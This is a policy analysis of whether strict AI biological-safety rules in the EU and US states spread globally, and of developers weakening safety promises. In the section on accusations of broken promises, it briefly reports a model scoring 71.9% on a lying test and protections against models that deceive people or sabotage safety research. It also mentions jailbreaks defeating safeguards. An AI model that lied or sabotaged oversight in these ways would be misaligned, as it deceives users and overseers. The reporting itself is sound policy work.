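The political scientist David Vogel described the original version of this pattern in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. California had set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and other governments then moved towards them. Vogel called this the California effect. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, a volume of essays that grew out of the book, contrasts the effect with the popular belief in a "race to the bottom", in which global competition drives standards down.

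Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, explain how one country's strict car emission limits could spread to others. A carmaker must meet the limits to sell cars in that country. Once it has redesigned its engines, it can save money by building the same car for its home market. It may then lobby its own government to adopt the strict limits, because rivals that sell only at home would have to pay for a redesign too. In the 1980s, German carmakers already built cars that met the stricter American limits, and this strengthened their government's support for tougher limits across Europe.

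A strict rule can spread in two ways. In a *de facto* effect, a company changes its product even in places where no law requires it. In a *de jure* effect, other governments copy the law. Only the de facto effect directly changes how much help an attacker gets from a model, although a copied law can lead to the same result later.

In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), the legal scholar Anu Bradford extended the idea from American states to the whole world, arguing that the EU can set global standards without treaties or the cooperation of other governments. In a later interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), she lists five conditions that must all hold for this to happen. The regulator needs a large market, the capacity to write and enforce rules, and the political will to make them strict. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers rather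 than capital. Companies must also find it impossible or unattractive to make separate versions for different markets, which Bradford calls non-divisibility.

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung applied this theory to the EU's AI Act two years before it became law. They tentatively expected parts of the Act to change products outside Europe. They thought this likely for general-purpose models in some cases, depending on how deep in the model developers would have to make changes. The draft they studied had no specific duties for such models, so their method is now more useful than their forecast.

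### How biological safeguards fit the conditions

The EU easily meets the condition on market size. Siegmann and Anderljung put its share of the global AI market at 15% or more, and few large developers would give that up. California is also too valuable for them to leave, at least under its present law.

Regulatory capacity is less certain. To use its new powers over models, the European Commission needs people who can judge a biological classifier, and they are scarce. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that without competent enforcement, a company could ignore a rule even inside Europe. There would then be no stricter product to spread elsewhere.

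The strictness condition is the most doubtful. A rule can raise the standard only if it requires more than a developer already does. Neither the state laws nor the EU Code of Practice sets a minimum performance level for classifiers, so a company that already has a strong classifier would not have to change it.

Ordinary users meet the fourth condition because they won't move abroad to use a different chatbot. Companies can shift their activities more easily. Siegmann and Anderljung give the example of a hedge fund that moves its assets out of Europe when a rule makes a financial product more expensive. Similarly, a drug company with laboratories in Munich and Boston could move virology work to Boston if the European version of a model blocked more of it. The customers most affected by biological safeguards are therefore also among those most able to avoid a regional rule.

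### Where a developer can split a model

The last condition matters most. Bradford gives four reasons why a company might not split its product. The law may make separate treatment impossible, as with a global merger, which cannot go ahead in one country at a time. The product may be technically hard to split. Making separate versions may sacrifice economies of scale. And the company may want a single brand, or worry that different versions would suggest to some customers that it cares less about them than about Europeans.

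For AI, Siegmann and Anderljung distinguish early from late "forking", the point at which versions of a system separate. If a rule affects the training data, the fork is early, and the developer may have to train a second model. If it affects only a filter or a setting, the fork can come late, and the developer can keep one model and change only the filter or setting. Tesla forked late when Europe revised its rules on driver assistance in 2018. It limited Autopilot in Europe through a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

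Biological safeguards fall at both ends of this range. The last column below is an inference from how each safeguard works, not a measurement.

| Safeguard | How a developer could vary it by place | Pressure towards one standard |
|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from training data | Train a second model | Strong |
| Protecting the model's weights | Hardly at all, if the same weights serve every market | Strong |
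| Capability tests | Hardly at all, since the results describe the model everywhere | Strong |
| Refusal training | Fine-tune a second copy and test it separately | Moderate |
| Classifiers | Apply different rules by account or location | Weak |
| Account monitoring | Assign more reviewers to some customers | Weak |
| Vetted access | Check some applicants more strictly | Weak |

A thief who copies the weights from a badly guarded data center has the whole model, so a strict European rule on weight security would protect people everywhere. A strict rule on classifiers might protect only the European service, since using different classifiers in different regions poses little technical difficulty, as Fable and Mythos show.

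Running a classifier worldwide also costs more than running it in one region, because it uses computing power on every exchange. Human review costs more too, because a company needs roughly twice as many reviewers for twice as many users. Siegmann and Anderljung compare such review to content moderation at Facebook, which employed between 15,000 and 35,000 moderators by one 2021 estimate.

Other pressures could still keep a developer to one standard. A developer with separate standards would have to explain in public why it answers a Texan's question about a pathogen but refuses a Belgian's. It would also have to identify European users. Siegmann and Anderljung expect this to be cheap as long as regulators accept a good-faith check of the user's internet address, which anyone can disguise. If regulators instead held the developer responsible for every European who evaded the check, separate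 standards would be much less attractive.

Competition may matter less than usual, because so few companies build frontier models. When a handful of firms dominate a market, they can all adopt the strict version and none loses customers to the others. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest this helps explain why Google and Facebook applied the EU's code on online hate speech worldwide.

### When the strict rule spreads

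Siegmann and Anderljung express the choice as a comparison of profits. In a simplified version, a developer facing a strict rule in one market picks the cheapest of three responses:

- leave the market and lose its profit, *P*
- use the strict safeguard everywhere, at a cost of *F + L + R*
- run separate versions, at a cost of *F + L + D*

Here *F* is the cost of building the safeguard. *L* is the cost of using it in the strict market, including customers lost because the model refuses too much, and *R* is the same cost in the rest of the world. *D* is the cost of keeping two versions, such as extra testing and location checks. The strict safeguard spreads if two things are true:

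**F + L + R < P and R < D**

The first inequality means the market is worth keeping even at the worldwide cost. The second means extending the safeguard to everyone else costs less than maintaining a second version. *F* and *L* drop out of the second inequality because the developer pays them either way.

In one hypothetical case, the EU requires developers to remove certain material from training data. In a second, it requires a broad classifier that blocks most virology. In a third, a small market requires the same classifier.

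| | Data rule, EU | Broad classifier, EU | Broad classifier, small market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the safeguard (*F*) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Use it in the strict market (*L*) | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Use it in the rest of the world (*R*) | 20 | 90 | 98 |
| Keep two versions (*D*) | 200 | 5 | 5 |
| **Cost of one strict version** | 40 | 110 | 110 |
| **Cost of separate versions** | 220 | 25 | 17 |
| **Cost of leaving (*P*)** | 400 | 400 | 15 |
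| **Cheapest response** | One strict version | Separate versions | Leave |

In the first case, the strictest rule becomes the common standard because a second model would cost the developer far more than a small loss in performance. In the second, the developer stays in the European market but uses the weaker classifier everywhere else. In the third, even a local version would cost more than the developer would earn in that market.

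More regimes can help the ratchet if they adopt the same strict rule. Each one reduces the number of customers outside the strict area, so *R* falls while *D* stays about the same. But in the second case *R* would have to fall from 90 to below 5, so nearly every market would need the rule, and the common standard would then come from legislation rather than from the ratchet.

Better engineering can also reduce *R*. A classifier that stops dangerous requests without blocking ordinary virology loses fewer customers, so a developer has less reason to confine it to Europe. Anthropic's August update to Fable 5 probably made the model's classifier cheaper to keep worldwide. Regulators who want a rule to spread therefore have reason to prefer precise safeguards to broad ones.

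The model assumes that a product built for the strict market is legal everywhere else. Siegmann and Anderljung make the same assumption and warn that incompatible rules would undermine the effect. Current rules on biological safeguards do not conflict in this way.

### What happened with cars

The most direct measurement comes from a Japanese subsidy. In 2009 Japan began paying buyers of fuel-efficient new cars about $700 to $1,500, or 5% to 10% of the price of an average car. *Global Policy Spillovers* (Ito, Sallee and Smith, 2026) examined whether the subsidy also changed the cars that Japanese companies sold in the United States.

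The study used data from 2003 to 2019 to compare two groups of models that Japanese companies sold in the United States. One group was also sold in Japan, so the subsidy gave the makers a reason to redesign those models. The other group was not sold there. Fuel economy in the two groups had followed similar trends before the subsidy. Afterwards, the fuel economy of the models sold in both countries improved by 8.65% in the United States relative to the others. The direct improvement in Japan was 25.2%, so about a third of it carried over to the cars sold in the United States.

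Even this partial effect cut emissions more in the United States than in Japan, because Americans buy more cars and drive them further. The Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago reports that the policy reduced carbon emissions by 0.75 megatons a year in Japan and 2.27 megatons a year in the United States. The difference depends on car use, so an AI rule would not necessarily do three times as much good abroad as at home.

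The result partly supports the decision rule. Ito and colleagues found that improving a car for Japan lowered the cost of improving its American version, mainly when the same factory made both. A language model served from the same weights in every country resembles cars made in the same factory, unlike a classifier that a developer can set differently for each account. The study examined a subsidy that companies were free to ignore, so a mandatory rule might spread more or less than the subsidy's standard did.

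A stricter rule can even lead to weaker products elsewhere. *Unintended Consequences from Nested State & Federal Regulations* (Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem, 2009) simulated what would happen if some American states limited greenhouse gases per mile more tightly than the federal government did. Federal rules limited the average emissions per mile of the cars each carmaker sold nationwide, so a carmaker that sold cleaner cars in the strict states could sell dirtier ones in the others. In the simulation, the dirtier cars offset 70% to 80% of the emissions saved by new cars in the strict states. None of the AI laws averages safeguards across users or models, so a developer that strengthened safeguards in one place would gain no similar allowance to weaken them elsewhere.

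There is fairly strong evidence that governments copy each other's car emission standards. Saikawa (2013), in *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, studied 129 countries over twenty years and found what looked like a race to the top, driven by countries' efforts to stay competitive as exporters. Perkins and Neumayer found that developing countries exporting more cars and parts to strict markets tended to have stricter limits at home. Their finding is a correlation between trade and laws, and it does not show how clean the cars were.

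The effect looks much weaker for rules that don't govern products. *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002) examined what industries in American states spent on reducing pollution from 1977 to 1994 and found "at best a minor role for California". One likely reason is that much of this spending concerns factories, and a company can run a cleaner factory in California than in Ohio without redesigning its products.

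American car rules also differ from AI rules in a way that helped the strictest rule spread. In 1965 a federal official, James Quigley, warned senators about carmakers facing separate rules in Delaware, Maryland and Pennsylvania. "You would go out of your mind," he said, according to the National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). Congress later barred states from setting their own limits, but let California apply for exemptions and let other states copy California's limits.

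The Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* reports that 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's vehicle emission limits by 2025. Together with California, they accounted for more than 40% of new light-duty vehicle registrations, by California's own estimate. The California effect in American cars therefore developed under two standards. It is good evidence that a strict standard can spread alongside one weaker standard, but poor evidence that it would spread among many different ones.

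### What happened with online privacy

Privacy rules are a closer comparison, because a website can easily treat users differently depending on where they live. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, gives people in Europe the right to have a company erase their personal data and to move that data to another service. Americans have no such rights under federal law.

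Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 Princeton thesis by Jeremy Colvin, which found that 58% of popular websites offered both rights to users in the United States. If that figure is correct, many companies gave Americans rights that European law did not require them to give. But the other 42% did not, so the effect was partial even for one of the EU's most influential laws.

The figure is also weak evidence about what caused the change. It covers a single point in time, so it does not show how many sites offered these rights before the GDPR. Some companies may have been preparing for California's own privacy law, which passed in 2018. A website can also offer a right but make it tedious to use.

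Bradford classes privacy as a case of technical non-divisibility, because the GDPR requires companies to build privacy into the design of their products. Colvin's result suggests that many companies either could separate their users or had not built privacy into their designs at all. Companies could probably separate users about as easily when applying biological classifiers. They may also have more reason to, since offering Americans the right to erase their data costs little, while a broad classifier can drive away paying laboratories.

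### Safeguards and laws on one timeline

For AI, people have mostly predicted the effect, not measured it. *SB 53*, an analysis from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, predicts that the California law will shape standards beyond the state. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) similarly predicts that it will influence companies nationwide, because most frontier developers are based in California. Both were written before the law took effect.

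If laws were driving biological safeguards, the safeguards should have become stronger around the dates of the laws. The table compares the dates of both. The company entries for 2025 come from the developers' own launch and safety documents, and each company had some protections before the step listed.

| Date | Law or government agreement | Biological safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act | |
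| September 2023 | | Anthropic promises stronger safeguards for models that could help with weapons of mass destruction |
| May 2024 | Leading AI companies sign the Seoul safety commitments | |
| June 2024 | The EU enacts the AI Act | |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 | |
| February 2025 | | Meta publishes a safety framework that covers biological weapons |
| May 2025 | | Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4 with new classifiers and tighter weight security |
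| June 2025 | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act | |
| July 2025 | The EU publishes its Code of Practice; SB 53 gains its main transparency duties | OpenAI launches ChatGPT agent with stronger biological safeguards |
| August 2025 | EU duties begin to apply | Google adds precautions to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think; xAI describes filters for biological and chemical weapons in Grok 4 |
| September 2025 | California signs SB 53 | |
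| December 2025 | New York signs the RAISE Act | |
| January 2026 | SB 53 applies | |
| June 2026 | | Anthropic launches Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked |
| August 2026 | EU enforcement powers begin | Anthropic narrows Fable 5's classifier |
| September 2026 | | Anthropic restricts dual-use biology on Opus 5.5 |
| January 2027 | The RAISE Act and most of Illinois' SB 315 apply | |

Four of the five companies took a visible step between May and August 2025. Meta's entry is a published framework, not a new safeguard. These steps came before any of the three states had a law in force, but just as the European duties were about to begin. Three explanations fit at least part of this pattern.

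### Practice, anticipation or capability

The simplest explanation is that lawmakers wrote into law what companies already did, as SB 53's defenders say. The dates support this for the leading companies, which had stronger safeguards in place before California's governor signed the bill.

It is less convincing for the rest. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 safety index, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities, such as help with bioterrorism. If only three companies did such tests, a law requiring every large developer to describe its testing created a new obligation for some of them. Tran writes that critics had called xAI's testing opaque.

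Companies might also have acted early because they expected the law to require it. The EU had enacted the AI Act a year before the cluster, and developers knew when its duties would start. This explanation fits xAI best. It published the Grok 4 document in August 2025, more than a month after the model's release and less than three weeks after the European duties began. But xAI had also signed the Seoul commitments, shown a draft framework in February and faced public criticism, and any of these could have led it to publish the document.

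The companies themselves pointed to their models' capabilities. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help someone with basic technical training make a weapon. OpenAI called its step a precaution and said it lacked definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Google acted after its model reached an early-warning level in tests. Developers have a reason to credit their own prudence rather than a regulator, but competitors whose models improve at a similar pace would reach such levels at about the same time.

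Later events also support this explanation. Anthropic launched the much more capable Fable 5 with broad blocks in June 2026, when no new biological rule took effect. It narrowed those blocks in August, just as the Commission gained its enforcement powers. If fear of the Commission had been the main influence, Anthropic would probably not have narrowed them then.

Rising capability therefore seems to explain the timing of the safeguards best. Law may still have affected how carefully companies built them or how much they disclosed, but we cannot separate those effects using the dates. A better test would be whether a developer strengthened a safeguard on an existing model when a law took effect, with no new model or newly discovered jailbreak to explain the change. No such change is publicly known from January 2026, when SB 53 began to apply. Anthropic's visible response to that law was a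 document, its Frontier Compliance Framework.

None of the five companies is known to have said that it adopted a biological safeguard because of a particular law. The nearest case is a cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 after the June export order. It apparently covers all users, so one government's demand changed the product everywhere, which is consistent with the ratchet effect. But that government had cut off access to the model, which is far stronger pressure than any of the state laws exerts.

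### Why the laws look alike

CSIS rejects the idea that the laws have similar wording because American states copied Europe, which would be a de jure Brussels effect. It points out that the first influential document on frontier models was American, President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order's compute threshold became the reference point for most of the state bills, and European negotiators used it as a benchmark when they wrote their own rules.

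CSIS believes the regimes evolved together, through people who worked on several of them. The researcher Rishi Bommasani, for instance, was vice chair of the EU Code's transparency group and a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which informed SB 53. Reviewers of the draft included Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, a co-author of the 2022 study on the Brussels effect.

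This explanation fits the dates better than one-way copying does, though it does not rule out European influence. People who worked on the Code brought its ideas to California, so a ratchet toward stricter rules could work partly through them. CSIS compares the content of rules, so its conclusion does not show whether developers changed their products.

The American laws did not simply converge on the strictest text either. Legislators who copy each other can spread a weak rule as easily as a strong one. CSIS describes a "lock-in effect" after California settled on the milder version of SB 53. The New York and Massachusetts bills quickly moved towards that version, although Illinois later added its audit requirement.

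### A stricter document with the same classifier

The strictest rule probably does become the common standard for documents. A framework published online for New York can be read in Texas, and a developer gains almost nothing by writing a vaguer one for California. Developers would also naturally meet the shortest incident-reporting deadline everywhere. In the decision rule, *R* is close to zero for these duties, so the strictest version spreads easily.

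Suppose a developer's classifier stops 90% of skilled test attacks. New York requires more detail than California, so the company replaces its ten-page account of its biological safeguards with a forty-page one and uses it everywhere. The common standard for documents has risen, but the classifier still lets through one attack in ten. The extra detail helps only if someone acts on it, such as a journalist who notices the 10% failure rate or an auditor who finds that the true rate is 20%.

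Even binding duties cannot spread a safeguard that nobody yet knows how to build. CSIS cites the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which warns that sophisticated attackers can often get past current safeguards and that the real-world effectiveness of many protections remains uncertain.

The Commission could test the stronger form of the ratchet by finding a biological classifier inadequate. The developer could then repair it for everyone or only for Europeans, and the low cost of splitting a classifier would favor a Europe-only repair. Such a repair would largely work for privacy, because it would protect the Europeans who use the service, but it would not work for biological misuse, since a virus made with a model's help in Texas could spread to Europe. This gives the Commission a reason to insist on a worldwide repair, but it has not yet tried to, and its power to do so is untested.

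## Whether binding promises lead developers to promise less

A publish-and-follow law can also work against the ratchet. California can fine large developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, and New York and Illinois will soon be able to as well, so every specific promise becomes a legal risk. A cautious lawyer would advise a company to make its promises vaguer or move them into a document that the law doesn't cover. The company's biological safeguards might stay as strong, but outsiders would find it harder to hold the company to them when a competitor is about to release a better model.

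### One promise in two versions

Suppose a developer wants to say how it tests its biological classifier. The table compares two invented versions of the promise.

| | Precise version | Vague version |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "An outside team will attack the classifier for 200 hours before each release. We will release the model only if the classifier stops 95% of the team's dangerous requests." | "We apply safeguards appropriate to the biological risk, informed by expert testing where practicable." |
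| What the developer must do | Hire the team, give it 200 hours, and hold back a model that scores below 95% | Have some safeguard and a reason for calling it appropriate |
| The team works for 120 hours, the classifier stops 91%, and the developer releases the model | Two broken promises | Probably none |
| What an enforcer needs to prove a violation | The team's timesheets and test results | Experts who can show that a 91% classifier is inappropriate |

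More enforcers make the vague version more attractive. If enforcer *i* has a chance *qᵢ* of proving a violation and would impose a fine *Fᵢ*, then:

**Expected penalty = q₁F₁ + q₂F₂ + … + qₙFₙ**

Suppose each state has a 20% chance of proving a breach if the promise is precise and a 2% chance if it is vague, and the fine is $1 million. Vague wording then saves the developer $180,000 in expected fines under one state's law and $540,000 under three. Neither sum matters much to a company with more than $500 million in revenue. A European fine could matter, since 3% of a $20 billion turnover is $600 million. But nobody has tested whether the Commission would treat one broken promise as a violation of the AI Act.

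Promising less saves a developer money mainly by avoiding delay. A developer that has made the precise promise must hold back its 91% model while staff repair the classifier, and a few weeks of lost sales could cost far more than the state fines. It would lose those sales even if the promise were voluntary, as long as it meant to keep it.

### A second document for regulators

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep one framework for regulators and another for their own standards. Anthropic's are the Frontier Compliance Framework and the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, calls this a "dual-track system". In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, its writer Gallagher describes Anthropic's compliance framework as much thinner than the RSP, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards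 attached to them.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, announced on May 28 (OpenAI, 2026), serves as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the one it keeps under the EU Code. Its biological thresholds are fairly specific. A model reaches the second of three tiers if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It reaches the third if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it can make a biological threat from start to finish with laboratory equipment and no human help.

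The safeguards are much vaguer. OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" for all severe risks together and ties no classifier, test score or vetting rule to either biological tier. It also promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable. The document is more concrete about unreleased model weights, listing encryption, multi-factor authentication and approval by more than one person. SB 53 specifically requires developers to describe how they protect those weights, which suggests companies give detail where a law requires it.

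Developers can have innocent reasons to keep two documents. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in the RSP for dangers such as existential threats, while California's definition covers much smaller disasters. OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework likewise doesn't depend on a legal compute threshold. Anthropic also didn't withdraw an enforceable promise by keeping the RSP voluntary, because no law had previously required the company to follow it. But the public missed a chance for the more detailed promises to become enforceable.

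Moving a promise to a voluntary document doesn't remove all the legal risk. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If a company claimed in a voluntary policy that a classifier was running when it was not, the attorney general could act. It would be much harder to punish a company for abandoning a plan it had sincerely meant to follow.

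### What Anthropic changed in its voluntary policy

Anthropic made the clearest retreat from a promise in a voluntary document. Until February 2026, its policy consisted of if-then commitments, under which a model that crossed a capability threshold needed stronger safeguards and the company would not train or release models without adequate ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

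The change affected its two main biological commitments differently. "ASL-3" in the table is Anthropic's name for the safeguards it first switched on in May 2025.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Model could help people with basic training make known weapons | ASL-3 safeguards required | ASL-3 safeguards or better, with classifiers at least as robust as the company's first ones |
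| Model could give more advanced help, such as with novel weapons | Stronger safeguards required, but largely undefined | At least ASL-3 protections, applied to more uses; a higher standard is only a recommendation to the industry |
| Safeguards are not ready | No training or release | A promise to delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |

The first commitment hardly weakened. Anthropic gave no percentage, but it named a minimum and promised not to go below it. This commitment covers novices, so it matters for the models already on sale.

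The commitment in the second row became weaker. Under the higher standard, even a well-resourced group would be unlikely to get past the safeguards reliably or to do catastrophic harm with stolen weights. Anthropic now recommends that standard but says it cannot commit to it unilaterally. This row may soon matter more than the first, because the company already finds it hard to say whether its best models have crossed the threshold for novel weapons.

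The remaining promises to delay would do little to reduce biological risk at present. Anthropic says it will delay a "highly capable" model if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its relevant competitors have stronger protections. It currently judges whether a model is highly capable by how much the model speeds up AI research, so a model could be very good at designing pathogens without triggering either promise. If a competitor finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it but not necessarily a delay.

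### Competition as the stated reason

Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the rewrite. First, its biological thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models pass most quick tests, but passing them does not prove that the danger is high, and longer laboratory studies take so much time that more powerful models are available before they finish. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the company thought a single developer might be unable to meet the highest security requirements. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

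According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who helped design the company's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had given in to that pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company couldn't make commitments alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

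Fear of legal penalties is not among these reasons, and it explains the change poorly. Anthropic had put its legal commitments in a separate document two months earlier, so breaking a promise in the RSP already carried less legal risk. The case supports a broader version of the argument, that developers weaken promises that begin to hurt their business, whether through fines or delayed releases.

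Specific promises can lead developers to build safeguards. Anthropic says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers, a biological safeguard, to comply with its own written ASL-3 standard, though the company has an interest in praising its old policy. Weaker promises could therefore mean weaker safeguards later, even if no developer switches any off now.

### Looser wording before the state laws

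Developers were already loosening their frameworks before any state required them to publish one. In October 2024, Anthropic removed a rule about how much computing power to use to bring out a model's abilities in tests. It also extended the limit on how many months of improvements to a model could accumulate before a full reassessment, from three to six. The company said the three-month schedule had led teams to test more often but less thoroughly. If so, the looser schedule may have improved safety.

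In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security requirements of its ASL-3 standard so that they no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It argued that an attacker was more likely to get around a model's safeguards with a jailbreak than by stealing its weights. The company may have been right about the risk, but the change also made the standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic activated it.

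Google DeepMind and xAI both revised their frameworks in 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that some of the changes made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. In one case, a February version stated what the company "would" do, and the later version used more discretionary wording. Legal caution is a possible explanation, because xAI's revision appeared in August and Google DeepMind's in September, shortly after European duties began to apply. The study warns, however, that a company can simplify its public text while strengthening its internal practice. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this has happened without a record of the reasons for each change.

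The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated more complete frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. But it said the frameworks had "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. Developers appear to have responded to the laws by writing longer frameworks that do not always commit them to more.

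### Accusations of broken promises

The first public test of SB 53's duty to follow a framework concerned cybersecurity. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk, which the watchdog said triggered special protections against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research.

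OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the protections were necessary only if a high-risk model could also operate independently for long periods. The company believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure this. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

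The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Gallagher, writing after March 20, still complained that nobody was making the companies follow their own rules. Three months after the accusation, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework and designated it as the framework SB 53 requires. The timing fits an incentive to promise less, but OpenAI did not give that reason, and it may have been preparing for the European Commission's enforcement powers, which were about to take effect.

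xAI's case shows how much easier a number is to check. In August 2025 the company promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, so California could not have fined the company. Anyone who compared the two figures could nevertheless see the problem, which is exactly why a cautious lawyer might have advised against publishing a limit.

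The Midas Project also accused Google of releasing a much-improved version of its Deep Think system in February 2026 without publishing a new risk evaluation. Google's framework calls for new tests after a "material increase in performance", and the system scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro on one reasoning benchmark. Google first said that its tests of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then added that it had run further tests and found the system safe to launch. None of these three disputes concerned biological safeguards. The accounts come largely from the group that made the accusations, although the companies' replies confirm that the meaning of their promises was in dispute.

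### What pushes developers to promise more

Legal advice sometimes favors specific commitments over vague ones. The law firm ZwillGen told developers in *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) that they might have to make their published safety protocols more specific to comply. A framework that said only "we manage biological risk responsibly" would leave out topics that SB 53 requires, and New York's requirement for detail makes it even riskier.

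The EU Code requires more. Developers must define risk tiers by measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models might pass the highest tier (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). These requirements probably explain why OpenAI's document is so much clearer about biological capabilities than about safeguards. Having two regimes strengthens the promise here, because OpenAI uses the same document in California, where the attorney general could in principle enforce tiers that the EU Code required.

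Audits and whistleblowers have a more mixed effect. They make it easier to discover that a developer skipped a promised biological test, but this also gives the developer more reason not to promise the test. Gallagher argues that Anthropic would probably pass an audit of its compliance framework because the company designed the framework to be easy to pass, though she is inferring that motive.

Public comparison works better against weak promises, because outsiders can criticize them. In July, for example, the Future of Life Institute called on Anthropic to reverse course on version 3.0. Comparison is harder when the text keeps changing. *Silent Revision* (2026) criticizes both SB 53 and the EU Code for treating a snapshot of the revised framework as enough. Anthropic had argued that SB 53 would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments. OpenAI promises to publish material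 changes to its legal framework, with reasons, within 30 days. Such a record makes it harder to weaken commitments quietly, but it would not stop a developer from weakening them openly, as Anthropic did.

### A minimum that everyone can accept

CSIS used the phrase "minimum common denominator" when it asked whether the measures shared by frontier AI laws would be enough. It thought these measures were the least that the various parties could agree on. As evidence that voluntary practice falls short, it cited a rating by SaferAI in which the best company scored 34% for the maturity of its risk management.

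The criticism applies twice to biological safeguards, because legislators settle on a duty that the industry can accept and each developer then decides how much to promise under it. A fourth or fifth law of the same kind would add more enforcers of that promise but would not require developers to promise more.

A stricter minimum would change this, because a developer couldn't avoid it by wording its promises carefully. It would also bind Anthropic's rivals, which would reduce the competitive pressure Anthropic complains about. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, now wanted the law to go further. One expert told Fortune that stricter rules could also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors.

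The difficulty is deciding who should write the minimum. Dean Ball, whom Gallagher quotes as a defender of SB 53's approach, argues that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher accepts this but doesn't want the companies to write the standards either. She points to American accounting, where an independent board of experts sets the rules under a federal regulator's supervision, but no comparable body exists for biological safeguards.

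A law could also require developers to publish test results instead of promises. If every developer had to report the share of attacks its biological classifier stopped, a company that truthfully reported 91% would break no commitment, and its lawyers would have less reason to hide the number. All developers would need to use the same test, because otherwise a company could raise its score by hiring weaker attackers.

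## Replacing state rules with one federal standard

Congress could set one minimum standard for the whole country. Critics of differing state laws want the same federal law to replace them. The effect on biological safeguards would depend on how much Congress required of developers and whether states could still require more. Floor preemption would make the federal rule a minimum and let stricter state rules stand, while ceiling preemption would bar states from requiring more. President Trump moved against state AI laws before Congress had settled either question.

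### The executive order of December 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on December 11, 2025. The order commits the government to a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI and gives officials six tasks. The last column below is an inference about how each task could affect a law like California's SB 53.

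| Task | Deadline | Possible effect on a law like SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A Justice Department task force challenges state AI laws in court | Task force set up by January 10, 2026 | A court could strike the law down |
| The Commerce Department lists "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | The state would risk a lawsuit and the loss of federal money |
| Commerce denies listed states part of a broadband fund, and other agencies consider similar conditions on their grants | March 11, 2026, for the broadband notice | The state might stop enforcing the law to keep the money |
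| The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considers a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models | Within 90 days of the Commerce list | The standard could displace the duties to publish frameworks and report incidents |
| The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains when federal law overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers | March 11, 2026 | Little, since SB 53 does not dictate answers |
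| White House advisers draft a law that would preempt conflicting state laws | None | Congress could displace the law |

The order exempts state laws on child safety, data centers and computing infrastructure, and a state's own purchase and use of AI. The list does not include catastrophic risk or biological weapons, although officials may add "other topics". Because the exemptions limit only the draft law, the task force could still sue over a state law on an exempt topic.

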